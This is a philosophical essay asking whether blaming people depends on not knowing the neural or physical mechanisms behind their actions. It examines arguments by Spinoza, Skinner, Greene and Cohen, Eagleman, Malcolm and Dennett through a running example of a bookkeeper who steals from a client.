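# Does Blame Depend on Not Knowing How Behaviour Is Produced?

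## What does it mean to say that blame depends on ignorance?

When people blame someone, they judge that the person did wrong, resent it and sometimes punish it, and they talk about what the person knew, wanted and intended. Some philosophers and scientists hold that people would stop talking this way if they could see the physical processes that produced the act. This idea is one part of the debate about free will, and it combines several claims that need separate evidence.

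A bookkeeper at a small firm moves $5,000 from a client's account into her own. She owes three months' rent, knows that the client seldom reads his statements, and plans to record the transfer as a payment to a supplier. Most people who hear this much will blame her.

The same act can also be described physically. Light from a screen reaches her retinas and sets off activity in the visual cortex. The activity spreads to the motor cortex, signals run down the spinal cord to her forearms, muscles contract, and her fingers press a series of keys. If it included every cell, this description would cover every movement she made, but it would contain no reference to rent, a client or a plan.

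Explaining what she did by her motives and plan is an intentional explanation, which cites what the agent believed, wanted and intended. Explaining it by neurons and muscles is a mechanistic explanation, which cites physical parts and their causal interactions but no reasons or purposes. The mechanistic explanation might remove the blame, or it might only leave out what people were blaming her for, just as an inventory of the paper and ink in a letter leaves out what the letter means without showing that it is meaningless.

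### Blame, blameworthiness and punishment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets aside the causal sense of the word, in which a hurricane can be to blame for wrecking a harbour. To blame someone in the sense at issue here is to hold a wrong against them in judgement, feeling or treatment. Philosophers disagree about which of these is essential. Pamela Hieronymi identifies blame with the judgement that someone has shown ill will. R. Jay Wallace thinks blame requires resentment, indignation or guilt. For T. M. Scanlon, to blame someone is to judge that she has damaged a relationship and to change one's attitudes and intentions towards her accordingly. The disagreement matters because a mechanistic account of behaviour might affect one of these responses but not the others. For example, the client could stop being angry at the bookkeeper and still take his business elsewhere.

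A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame, whether or not anyone blames them. Blame and blameworthiness can each exist without the other. A man may recognise that his accomplice's crime was wrong and feel only admiration for how well she carried it out. Hanna Pickard has pointed out that people can also go on blaming someone who they know does not deserve it.

Retributive punishment is justified by what the wrongdoer deserves, not by its good effects. *Retributive Justice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) isolates this idea with a thought experiment. A judge has to sentence a rapist whom illness has since left incapable of further violence. The judge could send him to a tropical island of his choice, as long as he regularly reports to a prison there to be filmed in prison clothes, so that the public believes he is suffering and the sentence still deters. Real suffering would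 prevent no further crime, yet many people think the sentence unjust because they believe he deserves to suffer. Arguments from mechanism threaten this retributive conviction more than they threaten punishment in general, since a court can bar the bookkeeper from handling other people's money simply to protect the money, without deciding what she deserves.

### Whose ignorance?

Suppose instead that the bookkeeper moved the 5,000 dollars to a new account because a forged letter on the client's headed paper asked her to. She did not know she was helping to rob him, and most people would stop blaming her once they learned this.

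Being misled about the facts is an ordinary excuse, and it is not the subject of this report. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed such cases in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will* (1982). His test is whether the person had reasonably good evidence for the belief she acted on, so an obvious forgery would not excuse the bookkeeper. It doesn't matter whether a swindler or chance misled her. A driver who crosses a junction after a storm has carried away the stop sign has the same excuse.

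In the original case, the bookkeeper knows what she is doing. The relevant ignorance is that of the onlookers, who cannot see how her brain produced her movements. This case is easy to confuse with that of the forged letter, because in both people may blame her less when they learn more. But learning about the forged letter corrects a mistake about what she believed, which improves the intentional explanation without anyone having to examine her brain.

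The philosopher P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), sorted pleas of this kind into two groups. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" invite the injured party to give up resentment over this injury while still seeing the agent as fully responsible. "He's only a child" and "That's purely compulsive behaviour on his part" invite the injured party to see the agent himself differently, with what Strawson called the objective attitude. Someone who takes this attitude sees a person as something to manage, treat, cure or train, or perhaps just to avoid. Its opposite is the participant attitude of someone involved in a relationship, which includes resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and anger. Someone who takes the objective attitude can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with the other person.

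A client who takes the participant attitude confronts the bookkeeper and demands an explanation. If he takes the objective attitude, he changes the passwords. Strawson observed that people can look on normal adults in this way too, for a while, as a refuge from "the strains of involvement" or out of curiosity. (He also argued that people could not give up the participant attitude altogether, but that is a further thesis and no part of the definition.)

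### Three ways of predicting a system

Dennett drew a related distinction between three ways of predicting behaviour, using a chess-playing computer as his example. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the input energy through the circuits. This would work in principle but be hopeless in practice. The design stance takes less work, because one predicts from what the machine was built to do and assumes that nothing has broken, much as a typist expects a bell when the carriage nears the margin. Against a good program, even the designer has to use the intentional stance and ask which move would be reasonable given the machine's information and goal. Dennett required only that such predictions succeed, not that the computer really have beliefs.

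The intentional stance differs from Strawson's participant attitude. A hunter can take the intentional stance towards a tiger, predicting what it will do by asking what would be sensible for it to do, and still be willing to shoot it. A detective can work out where a bookkeeper will hide money without resenting her. Dennett therefore distinguished a fourth, "personal" stance, which adds moral commitment to the intentional one. But he thought that nobody can take a moral stance towards a system without first taking the intentional stance towards it. If mechanism undermined the intentional stance, it would therefore endanger responsibility too.

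Dennett also noticed that people mostly give physical explanations when something has stopped working, such as a computer that is unplugged or has flood water inside it. The same holds when they explain what a person did. He imagined what looks like a well-aimed kick, until a doctor shows that an epileptic discharge in the brain contracted the leg muscles. An intentional kick also has physical causes in the brain, so having a physical cause doesn't explain why we excuse the kicker. If the bookkeeper had struck those keys during a seizure, people would excuse her because she had no plan to steal, and the mention of neurons would have little to do with it. Anyone who wants to know how a mechanistic explanation affects blame has to separate its effect from the effect of malfunction, which usually accompanies it.

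### Mechanism, determinism and predictability

Mechanism is the thesis that human movements have complete mechanistic explanations. Norman Malcolm gave a strict version in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). He imagined a theory of the nervous system in which every law has the form "whenever an organism with a certain structure is in a certain neural state, it makes a certain movement". The theory would explain every bodily movement except those caused by outside forces, without referring to desires, aims or intentions. Malcolm took mechanism to be a special case of determinism. Dennett used the term more widely, allowing that a mechanistic explanation might contain gaps of pure randomness, as explanations of the behaviour of electrons do. His usage is better here because it does not settle by definition how mechanism and determinism are related.

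Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that moral responsibility can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Determinism is different from predictability, which is about what someone can work out beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats the two as logically unconnected when the predictors are human beings or otherwise finite.

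Each of the three can hold without the other two:

- Mechanism alone. An atom decays in the bookkeeper's brain, purely by chance, and tips a neuron into firing. Her movement still has an explanation wholly in terms of physical parts. But the past did not fix it, and nobody could have foreseen it.
- Determinism alone. Imagine that the bookkeeper has an immaterial soul which moves her body, and that strict laws fix each state of the soul from the one before. Mechanism is then false of her. Now add that the tiniest difference in the soul's state grows into a large difference in what she does. This is sensitive dependence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) illustrates with a butterfly in Argentina whose wingbeat leads to a tornado in Texas. No finite observer could measure her state finely enough to predict her, although the laws leave nothing open.
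- Predictability alone. A colleague who knows her habits says on Monday that she will be at her desk by nine on Tuesday, and he is nearly always right. He would be just as reliable if an immaterial soul moved her and if chance made that soul late one morning in a hundred.

Predictability threatens blame the least of the three. The colleague may also have expected the theft, but that does not excuse the thief.

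Mechanism and determinism raise different worries. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on determinism describes a man called Ted who fetches a beer when the football starts. The immediate causes of his trip are that the game is on, that he feels thirsty and that he enjoyed other Saturdays like this one. These look like good reasons for going, and they don't seem to threaten his freedom. His freedom seems threatened when someone says that the state of the world in 1900, plus the laws of nature, entailed that he would go. So determinism worries people because it traces an act to causes long before the agent's birth. Mechanism worries people because the causes are neurons, which nobody resents, and this worry would remain even if the causes went back only half a second.

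### Four claims

Someone who says that blame depends on ignorance of the mechanism may mean any of the following.

- The explanatory claim: a complete physical explanation of an act leaves reasons with nothing to explain. Evidence that the bookkeeper's fingers would have moved in the same way whatever she had wanted would support it, and evidence that a different wish would have led to different movements would count against it.
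- The conceptual claim: to blame is to assume something that a full mechanistic account would show to be false. Its defenders have to name the assumption and show that mechanism contradicts it, while an opponent can answer by showing that people blame perfectly well without it.
- The psychological claim: people blame less once they see the mechanism behind an act. This one is open to experiment, by telling some people only about the rent and the false entry, telling others about the neurons as well, and comparing how much they blame.
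- The practical claim: the practice of blame works only while those who take part misunderstand it. It would look right if reproach and apology stopped having any effect among people who understood how brains produce behaviour, and wrong if such people went on holding each other to account with the same results.

It is easy to move from one of these claims to another without noticing. The philosopher John Hospers remarked that the more thoroughly people know the causes of someone's behaviour, the more they tend to exempt that person from responsibility. As worded, this is the psychological claim. Dennett quoted the remark as an instance of the principle that mechanistic explanations make explanations by desire and belief false, which is the explanatory claim. Watson read a different article by Hospers as concluding from psychoanalytic examples that behaviour is unfree because it is determined.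 That conclusion is about what freedom requires, so it is closest to the conceptual claim, and counting how often people make exemptions could not establish it.

None of the four claims follows from another without a further premise. Suppose that jurors see a film of the activity in the bookkeeper's brain as she made the transfer, and they stop being angry with her. The psychological claim is then true of them. But the film may show only that her brain was active while she stole, which is true of everyone who steals, and it may contradict nothing they had assumed in blaming her. In that case they were mistaken to stop. Malcolm came close to conceding something similar about himself. He had argued that complete neural explanations would exclude purposive ones, but he admitted in a postscript that he had not really proved it. He reported that movements lose "the aspect of action" for him when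 he thinks of them as neurally caused, and he allowed that a false picture might be responsible for this impression.

Conversely, blame might rest on a false assumption and persist even after people learn that it is false, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after one has measured them. The jurors would then be wrong to keep blaming. Predicting that people will blame less is therefore different from arguing that they should, though a writer can do both, as Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen do for retributive punishment.

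The explanatory and conceptual claims are the most closely connected. If the bookkeeper's reasons explain nothing about what she did, and if blaming her assumes that she took the money for a reason, then blaming her assumes something false. The second condition is a premise about blame, though a plausible one. The conceptual claim could also be true even if the explanatory claim is false. The unpaid rent might explain the theft, but blaming her might also assume that she had a power to choose otherwise that no mechanism could give her.

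The practical claim could be true of a community that can keep its members honest only by teaching them that the will has no causes. Blame would work there only if people believed the myth, even if the concept of blame did not require the myth to be true. Another community might decide that blame rests on a mistake but knowingly continue to blame people because doing so prevents theft.

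## Who has argued that knowing the causes dissolves blame, and how?

The idea that people blame one another because they do not know what causes behaviour is much older than brain science. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza argued for it in the seventeenth century, when, as he noted, nobody knew enough about the body to explain all its functions. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner made a similar argument in 1971 about the effects of reward and environment. In this century the neuroscientists Joshua Greene, Jonathan Cohen and David Eagleman have applied the idea to criminal law. They all expected blame to weaken as people learned more, but for different reasons.

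### The feeling of freedom

Spinoza thought that everything happens by necessity and that people fail to notice this about themselves. In the appendix to the first part of his *Ethics* (1677), he expects everyone to grant that people are born knowing nothing about the causes of things, but want what is useful to them and are aware of wanting it. Because they are aware of their desires and never think to ask what caused them, they believe that they are free. He adds that the notions of praise and blame come from this belief.

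Spinoza's best example is a drunk man who is sure he is speaking freely but, once sober, wishes he had kept quiet. A dreamer, similarly, seems to himself to decide to keep a secret, just as he might when awake. Spinoza asks whether there are then two kinds of decision, one illusory and the other free, and concludes that all decisions arise by the same necessity.

The examples show that feeling free is poor evidence that a decision had no cause, but not that every decision is like the drunk man's. A sober man can usually keep quiet, and this is a real difference between the two men even if causes determine what each of them says.

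The psychologist Daniel Wegner gave a modern version of Spinoza's explanation in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). Greene and Cohen summarise it and accept most of it in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004). Wegner argues that people feel free because they are unaware of the deterministic processes in their own heads. A woman who reaches for a cup notices that she wanted coffee, but not the brain activity behind the wanting. Her action therefore seems to come only from a mental state, and she imagines that she is a non-physical cause of physical events, which Greene and Cohen call an "uncaused causer".

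Spinoza and Wegner both have to assume that people treat their view of their own minds as complete. That may well be true, but it does not follow from people's ignorance of causes. People are unaware of most of what their livers do, yet they do not conclude that livers work without causes.

### Hating less by understanding more

Spinoza's argument about blame itself depends on his definition of hatred as pain accompanied by the idea of an external cause. When the client hates the bookkeeper who stole from him, he feels the pain of the loss and thinks of her as its cause. If he thinks of her as free, he thinks of her as the only cause and directs all his hatred at her. If he comes to think that something determined her to steal, he sees her as one cause among many and hates her less. But Spinoza argues that thinking of her as free is simply thinking of her without knowing what determined her.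 The client's hatred is therefore at its strongest because he doesn't know what determined her to steal, and he can weaken it by understanding more.

Spinoza offers this as a kind of therapy. He advises readers to reflect in advance on the wrongs people commonly do, and to remember that people, like everything else, act by the necessity of their nature. Someone who has practised this will find that most wrongs occupy little of his attention. If a grievous wrong makes him angry, he will overcome the anger sooner, though "not without a spiritual conflict". Spinoza thinks the knowledge works best when applied to particular things that one pictures distinctly and vividly. Greene and Cohen later expected brain scans to have their effect in much the same way.

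Hatred probably does not shrink when it has more causes. If two people had planned the theft together, the client would probably not resent each of them only half as much as someone who had planned it alone.

Spinoza's illustration also raises a question about how much the mechanism matters. Nobody pities a baby for being unable to walk or talk, he says, but if most people were born adult and only a few as babies, everyone would pity the babies. People accept infancy because they think it natural and unavoidable, and they did so long before anyone studied how the nervous system matures. The client could likewise decide that the theft was unavoidable without knowing anything about neurons, or learn a great deal about neurons and still think she could have left his money alone.

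### Credit and visible causes

Skinner, a behaviourist, explained what people do by their genes and by the rewards and punishments in their environment. He wrote more about credit than about blame, but he expected knowledge of the causes to affect both in the same way. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) he observed that how much credit people receive depends on how visible the causes of their behaviour are: "We withhold credit when the causes are conspicuous" (republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021).

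Skinner gave the examples of a television speaker who reads from a prompter that the audience can't see, and a lecturer who glances at his notes only when he thinks nobody will notice. Both seem to be speaking from memory, and Skinner thought that they win credit by hiding what controls their behaviour. He explained the difference between voluntary and involuntary behaviour in the same way. In *About Behaviorism*, he wrote that people call a sneeze involuntary because the pepper is an obvious cause, while the cause of voluntary behaviour is "simply harder to spot".

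But visibility doesn't seem to explain these cases. The hidden prompter leads the audience to credit the speaker with a feat of memory he hasn't performed. When they notice the prompter, they correct a mistake about what he did, as in the case of the forged letter. If he had instead learned the speech by heart, and the audience found out that he had rehearsed it every evening for two weeks, the cause of his fluency would be just as visible, but most audiences would give him more credit. The account of voluntary behaviour has the same weakness. When someone buys an umbrella in a downpour, the rain is as obvious a cause as the pepper, but the purchase is still voluntary.

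Skinner predicted that as researchers find more of the causes of behaviour, the achievements for which a person deserves credit will "seem to approach zero". He expected people to resist by challenging the evidence and the science. He also drew the stronger conclusion that a scientific analysis moves both credit and blame to the environment, and that traditional practices then lose their justification.

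That conclusion depends on a premise about what justified praise and blame in the first place. Skinner took this premise from what he called the traditional view, which holds that people are free because their behaviour is uncaused, and are therefore responsible for what they do. Someone who thinks responsibility never required uncaused behaviour can accept every cause Skinner mentions and go on praising and blaming.

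The linguist Noam Chomsky (1971) attacked the book in *The New York Review of Books*. He called its speculations "devoid of scientific content" and denied that they gave even the outline of a possible science of human behaviour. If he was right, Skinner had not made the causes of anyone's behaviour more conspicuous. This seriously challenges Skinner's claim that science was already replacing the autonomous agent with the environment, but it doesn't settle what would happen to blame if someone did produce such a science.

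### Minds as uncaused causers

Greene and Cohen, who gave the fullest statement of the argument, believed that neuroscientists would explain how behaviour is produced. They began by conceding that this would not change the law's stated doctrine. Legal responsibility, they say, depends on whether a defendant had a general capacity for rational choice, meaning that he had beliefs and desires and could act in a way that served those desires. Neuroscience is unlikely to show that people in general lack this capacity. On this point they agree with the legal scholar Stephen Morse, who denies that a cause in the brain is by itself an excuse.

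They think that the public cares about something else. When people hear about a crime they ask whether it was really him, or whether it was his upbringing, his genes or his brain. The question makes sense only if there is a "him" apart from all of these. Greene and Cohen find the same assumption among experts. Jonathan Pincus, who studied criminal behaviour and the brain, compared the will to a composer and the brain to an orchestra, so that the orchestra might be at fault when a performance goes badly. Laurence Steinberg and Elizabeth Scott, who argued for punishing adolescents more leniently, wrote that "at least some" of the differences between adolescents and adults have a basis in the brain. Greene and Cohen reply that unless the mind is something separate from the brain, all of them do. (These examples show how a few experts expressed themselves, which is thin evidence about what most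 people believe.)

To explain why people think this way, Greene and Cohen suggest that humans have one mental system for understanding physical objects, folk physics, and another for understanding minds, folk psychology. Some of their evidence comes from people with autism, who tend to have trouble with problems about what others think but do very well with problems about how the parts of a machine behave. They also describe Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 short film, in which a big triangle chases a little circle around the screen while a little triangle keeps moving between them. Most viewers see the little triangle as protecting the circle, and some call the big triangle a bully. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain described the film without any social terms, although her sight and speech were intact.

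From here the argument runs in four steps:

1. To see something as morally responsible, one must first see it as having a mind.
2. People intuitively think of a mind as an uncaused causer, which moves a body without any physical cause.
3. So when they see something as a physical object that obeys deterministic laws, they stop seeing it as a mind.
4. So they also stop seeing it as deserving praise or blame, and a person looks no more blameworthy than a brick.

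Most of the evidence concerns whether the two systems exist. Greene and Cohen only "suggest" the second step, on which the rest of the argument depends, and a person could have a special system for detecting minds without supposing that minds are uncaused.

The triangle film is also a problem for the third step. Viewers know that they are watching drawings, that the big triangle has no wishes and that somebody made it move, but they still see a bully. Greene and Cohen themselves remark that viewers can't help it. If knowing how the triangle moves does not stop people from seeing a bully, knowing how a brain works might not stop them from seeing a wrongdoer. Greene and Cohen would answer that it depends on how vivid the physical details are, and they think neuroscience will make them very vivid.

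### A film of someone choosing salad

A philosopher can argue that human decisions are wholly mechanical, but most people do not care for philosophical arguments. Greene and Cohen say that as long as the mind is a "black box", anyone can go on believing that something uncaused happens inside it. They expect neuroscience to turn the box into a "transparent bottleneck". The brain is a bottleneck because everything that influences a person's behaviour, from her genes to the advice her grandmother gave her when she was six, has to act through it. It would be transparent if scientists could watch what happens there.

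They imagine a scanner that follows every neuron in a brain, and a film of your own brain choosing between soup and salad. Software colours the neurons that favour soup red and the neurons that favour salad blue. You slow the film down and trace how one neuron affects another, until you find the moment when the blue neurons in the prefrontal cortex out-fire the red ones. The blue neurons take control of the area that prepares movement, and you hear yourself order the salad.

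Someone who watched this film would learn that her choice was a physical process. She might still think of it as her own, because the colours show which neurons stand for which dish. They let her see a preference for salad outweigh a preference for soup, rather than just many cells firing, and that is roughly what she took a choice to be before anyone scanned her.

Greene and Cohen then imagine such a scanner in every classroom and ask what people who grew up with it would think as jurors in the trial of a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage. Today's jurors might wonder whether it was really him or his uncontrollable anger, whether he could have done otherwise and whether he truly deserves to suffer. Greene and Cohen think these questions will no longer seem important. The law would still punish him for practical reasons, but trying to separate the truly guilty from the victims of "neuronal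 circumstances" would seem pointless.

This reasoning has a gap. If the jurors give up the idea of a self apart from the brain, they can no longer separate the man from his brain, whether to blame him or to excuse him. They might conclude that nobody deserves blame, or that the man is his brain and so he did it. Greene and Cohen expect the first conclusion because they think blame was always directed at the uncaused self. If it was directed at a man who killed his wife out of jealousy, the film gives the jurors no reason to excuse him.

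They call the forecast "an empirical prediction that may or may not hold". They accept that people may never fully reason themselves out of believing in free will, and they compare the belief to the impression that space is flat. Physicists say that space is curved, which a shopper in a supermarket can ignore but someone planning a spacecraft launch should not. Similarly, people might go on resenting each other in daily life but set the resentment aside when they write criminal laws or decide whether to execute someone.

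The philosophers Fileva and Tresan (2015), in *Will Retributivism Die and Will Neuroscience Kill It?*, argue that the forecast could come true for a different reason. They reject the case against free will, but they agree that retributive punishment will probably decline, and they welcome this. They expect it to decline because people's compassion will widen to include prisoners, and they compare this with the decline of racism, which they think owed little to discoveries in biology. Retributive punishment could therefore disappear without confirming Greene and Cohen's explanation. Psychologists have since tried to test that explanation by showing people the neuroscience, changing nothing else, and checking whether they blame less.

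Greene and Cohen want to give up retribution but keep some form of responsibility. They are consequentialists about punishment, meaning they justify it by its good effects, such as deterring crime and containing dangerous people. A consequentialist still has reason to excuse young children and the insane, because the law can't deter them, and to excuse people who acted under threat of death. Greene and Cohen are even willing to say that everyone else acts freely in a derivative sense.

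They support this with an old French proverb, "to know all is to forgive all", which they take to mean that nobody seems to deserve punishment once we see the causes of his behaviour vividly enough. The proverb fits their argument badly, because we forgive people who are to blame, and if the causes show that a man was never to blame, there is nothing to forgive him for. More knowledge also doesn't always seem to lead to forgiveness. The client might have forgiven the bookkeeper's theft until he learned that she had chosen him because he trusted her.

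### Does culpability depend on the scanner?

Eagleman, in *The Brain on Trial* (2011), starts from conditions that doctors can already detect. In the early hours of 1 August 1966, Charles Whitman, a 25-year-old former marine, killed his mother and his wife. Later that day he carried a footlocker of guns to the top of the University of Texas Tower in Austin. By Eagleman's count, he killed 13 more people and wounded 32 before the police shot him. He left a note describing "unusual and irrational thoughts" and asking for an autopsy to find out whether something in his brain had changed. The medical examiner found a tumour about as wide as a nickel pressing on the amygdala, a region involved in fear and aggression.

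Eagleman asks whether Whitman's tumour changes how far the killings were his fault. The case is weak evidence on its own, since nobody can know what Whitman would have done without the tumour. Eagleman's case of a 40-year-old man he calls Alex is stronger. Alex suddenly developed a sexual interest in children, and doctors found a large tumour in his orbitofrontal cortex. The interest disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour. It began to return the following year because part of the tumour had grown back, and disappeared again after a second operation.

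Eagleman thinks that jurors put people like Alex on one side of a "fault line" and common criminals on the other. But the common criminal is there partly because nobody has examined his brain closely, and present instruments might find nothing even if someone did. He expects that as instruments improve, scientists will find biological problems in more offenders, and jurors will move them across the line. Eagleman objects that a just legal system can't let culpability depend on current technology, because the same man could then be culpable at the start of a decade and not at the end. He also thinks that no meaningful line separates a person's biology from his decisions. He concludes that courts should stop considering blameworthiness and ask how likely the offender is to do it again and what would help him. They would still lock up dangerous people for as long as they remained dangerous.

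Eagleman is right that culpability can't depend on the scanner, but it does not follow that courts should give up the idea of culpability. An excuse like Alex's rests on a lost capacity. If the tumour left him unable to control what he did, he was unable to control it before anyone scanned him. Better scans over Eagleman's decade therefore change whom the court blames without changing who is blameworthy. Similarly, a man convicted in 1985 and cleared by a DNA test in 2005 was innocent all along, and nobody proposes to abolish guilt because tests improve.

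Greene and Cohen share many of Eagleman's conclusions, but one of their points supports this reply. They note that neuroscientists can tell whether a brain structure matters for rational judgement only by checking whether damage or activity there goes with irrational behaviour. Behaviour is therefore more direct evidence of a lost capacity than a scan is, so Whitman's tumour can't settle his case without evidence of what he was able to do. His note describes a long fight against violent impulses, which suggests he was losing control. But he wrote it the evening before and packed the guns, which suggests he could still plan and perhaps could still have stopped.

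Eagleman himself gives an example of a biological cause that excuses nobody. Carriers of the Y chromosome, he writes, are eight times as likely as other people to be arrested for murder, and they make up 98.1 per cent of prisoners on death row. He uses the example to show that people do not start out equal. But readers do not then excuse murderers for being male, probably because they think that men can refrain from murder. This also counts against Skinner, who thought responsibility "particularly weak" when one can trace behaviour to genes. His examples were ugliness and colour blindness, which are not actions.

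Capacities such as self-control come in degrees, as Eagleman stresses, and a defendant whose weakness no test can detect may get less mercy than one with a visible tumour. That is unfair, and it gives courts a reason to be cautious about how severely they punish and to look for better evidence. But it is unfair only because the two defendants may be equally blameworthy, so the complaint relies on blameworthiness, the notion Eagleman wants courts to drop.

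### Which claims the arguments need

Spinoza's therapy depends on the psychological claim that people blame less when they see the causes. He does not need the explanatory claim that a physical explanation leaves reasons with nothing to explain, because he held that a decision and the corresponding state of the body are one thing described in two ways. To show that blame is a mistake, he would need the conceptual claim that blaming someone assumes something false. His remark that praise and blame arose from a belief in freedom does not establish this, because a practice can begin with a false belief and later do without it, as chemistry did with the alchemists' belief that they could make gold.

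Skinner needs the psychological claim for his forecast about credit and the conceptual claim for his conclusion that the old practices have lost their justification. He also needs a version of the explanatory claim that refers to the environment instead of neurons, because he wanted to replace explanations that appeal to states of mind.

Greene and Cohen need the psychological claim for their prediction about jurors and the conceptual claim for their recommendation, though only as it applies to retributive punishment. They don't need the explanatory claim, since even their Mr Puppet, whom scientists designed to become a murderer, acts on his own beliefs and desires. At least for legal punishment, they reject the practical claim that blame works only while people misunderstand it. Wegner comes closer to that claim, since according to Greene and Cohen he thinks free will is an illusion that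 society needs.

Eagleman uses the psychological claim to explain why jurors will move the fault line, but his case for dropping blameworthiness depends on the conceptual claim. He thinks a court can blame a man only by separating him from his biology. But if a court needs to establish only that the man could understand and control what he was doing, the fact that his brain produced the act does not rule out blaming him.

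## Does a complete physical explanation leave anything for reasons to explain?

If a physical explanation of the theft leaves reasons with nothing to explain, then the bookkeeper's unpaid rent and her plan had no part in it. Watson calls this view explanatory incompatibilism. He points out that it threatens blame more deeply than an excuse does, because someone with an excuse is still an agent who might have been to blame, but if reasons explain nothing, there are no agents to excuse. Malcolm argued for this view in detail in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), though he thought nobody could consistently assert the theory that leads to it.

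### The man on the ladder

The wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it back. Malcolm sets out the everyday explanation as a short argument. Anyone who wants his hat back and believes he must climb a ladder to get it will climb if nothing prevents him. This man had the desire and the belief, and nothing prevented him, so he climbed. The neural explanation has the same form, but its general premise is a law linking neural states to movements.

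The first general premise is true because of what "want" means, while the neural premise is an empirical law that could turn out to be false. If the man has a ladder, does not fear heights and has no other reason to stay on the ground, but still does not climb, we conclude that he did not really want the hat, so no experiment could refute the first premise.

Malcolm concludes that neural laws cannot be more basic than the principle about wanting. He contrasts that principle with the rule that people who go without food get hungry, which holds only because their cells starve and would fail if their cells did not starve. The principle about wanting cannot fail, so it does not depend on any law of that sort. A neural theory could therefore never show that the principle is false, only that it applies to nobody.

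Norman Malcolm thinks a complete physical theory of behaviour would show that intentions never cause movements. His example is a man climbing a ladder to fetch his hat. The theory gives sufficient conditions for each of the man's movements, so he would have moved in the same way even if he had not intended to climb or to fetch his hat. But if an intention causes a movement, the movement would not have happened without it. Philosophers now use the term "bypassing" for the idea that behaviour is produced without passing through the agent's beliefs, desires and decisions.

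Malcolm supports this step with a story about a door. A man turns the knob, but a hidden electric mechanism unconnected to the knob opens the door at that moment, so he did not open it. If a second mechanism turned the knob, he did not turn it either. He can still say that he moved his hand, until the neural theory explains that movement too without reference to his intention.

The argument depends on the claim that the man would have climbed the ladder even if he had not wanted his hat. This does not follow from the neural theory, which implies that his neural state was enough to make him climb, but not that he would have been in that state without the desire. If wanting the hat depended on the state of his brain, then without that desire his brain would have been in a different state, and the theory itself might predict that he would stay on the ground.

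Malcolm expected a reply of this kind from philosophers who identify the intention with the neural state. He objected that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain, and that nobody could explain how having an intention and being in a neural condition could be the same property. But Douglas Long, in *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*, observes that a mechanist needs much less than identity, only that in this man on this occasion certain brain events would not have occurred if he had not wanted his hat. Long also rejects the comparison with the door. Because the electric mechanism worked independently of the man's hand, we deny that he opened the door. But finding that neurons produced the movement of his hand does not show that they worked independently of him.

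Malcolm had a better answer to epiphenomenalists, who hold that brain states cause both intentions and movements and that intentions cause nothing. On their view, it could be a law of nature that people never do what they intend, which Malcolm found absurd.

### Can anyone assert mechanism?

Malcolm argues that if mechanism rules out intentions, nobody can assert that mechanism is true. Asserting something means uttering a sentence intentionally, so the assertion would itself be a counterexample. He compares this with the sentence "I am unconscious". I cannot truthfully assert that I am unconscious, but someone else can, whereas nobody can consistently assert universal mechanism. Nor could anyone have rational grounds for asserting it, because saying something for a reason is also intentional. A mechanist could avoid this only by exempting himself from mechanism, and he would then have to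 believe that he was the only person who ever meant anything.

Malcolm argues that if the universe had contained only organisms whose every movement a neural theory could explain, nobody in it could have reported discovering this. He allows that such a universe might have existed, and he does not infer that mechanism is false.

This paradox adds no independent support to the explanatory claim, because it arises only if the argument about the ladder is sound. If neurons and reasons can both explain the same utterance, a neuroscientist can have good grounds for asserting mechanism while her brain moves her tongue. The paradox is more of a reason to doubt that the two explanations exclude each other. Malcolm's postscript shows that he was not sure he had proved that they do.

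Dennett agrees that no one can treat everyone, including themselves, as a mere mechanism, because having any view of the world involves having beliefs. But he denies that this prevents a mechanistic theory from applying to human beings.

### Sensitivity to reasons

Dennett's own argument begins with a desk calculator. Someone asks you whether it will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. You do the multiplication on paper and say yes. He tells you that his wife, who is no mathematician, designed it, so you study the blueprints. Then he says that he has just dropped it, so you have to examine the parts. You are no longer assuming that the calculator is good at arithmetic, or even that it works as designed, but you aren't assuming the opposite either. If you predict from the physics that it will display 108, that is still the right answer to the multiplication. Similarly, explanations of a chess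 computer's move from the physical, design and intentional stances could all be correct.

Physical explanations seem to exclude reasons because people tend to think of breakdowns such as the epileptic kick. Dennett also imagines a man who never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain. This rules out both explanations, because with that lesion he could not have said the word even to win a bet or please his father.

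Dennett relies on a distinction between inputs that affect a person as information and inputs that bypass his understanding. If you creep up behind someone and yell "flinch, please!", he flinches, but he is not complying with your request. An argument also acts physically, by moving air, vibrating the listener's eardrums and changing his brain. So even if physical causes produced a man's behaviour, someone might still have been able to argue him out of it, because an argument would have changed those causes.

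A mechanistic explanation of behaviour excludes a rational one when it shows that the behaviour was insensitive to reasons. Suppose that just before the bookkeeper pressed the last key, an email had told her that auditors would check this client's account on Friday. If she would have stopped, the process that moved her fingers was sensitive to reasons, and a neuroscientist could in principle trace how the email changed it. The email would have made no difference if she had been having a seizure.

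The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defined behaviour as rational if some logically relevant consideration can influence it. He concluded that neither a man's glands nor any other prior cause can determine rational behaviour, so it cannot have sufficient physical causes. Dennett took him to mean that a physical mechanism is too rigid to be rational, and answered with the example of the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again, which one wasp did forty times.

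Dennett accepts that any finite mechanism, including a human brain, must have blind spots of this kind. It follows only that people are imperfectly rational. He thinks a short mechanical explanation of a piece of behaviour rules it out as an action, but twenty volumes describing a man's control system might not. The difference is in how many considerations the system can take into account, not in the length of the description, since a complete account of a seizure might also fill twenty volumes.

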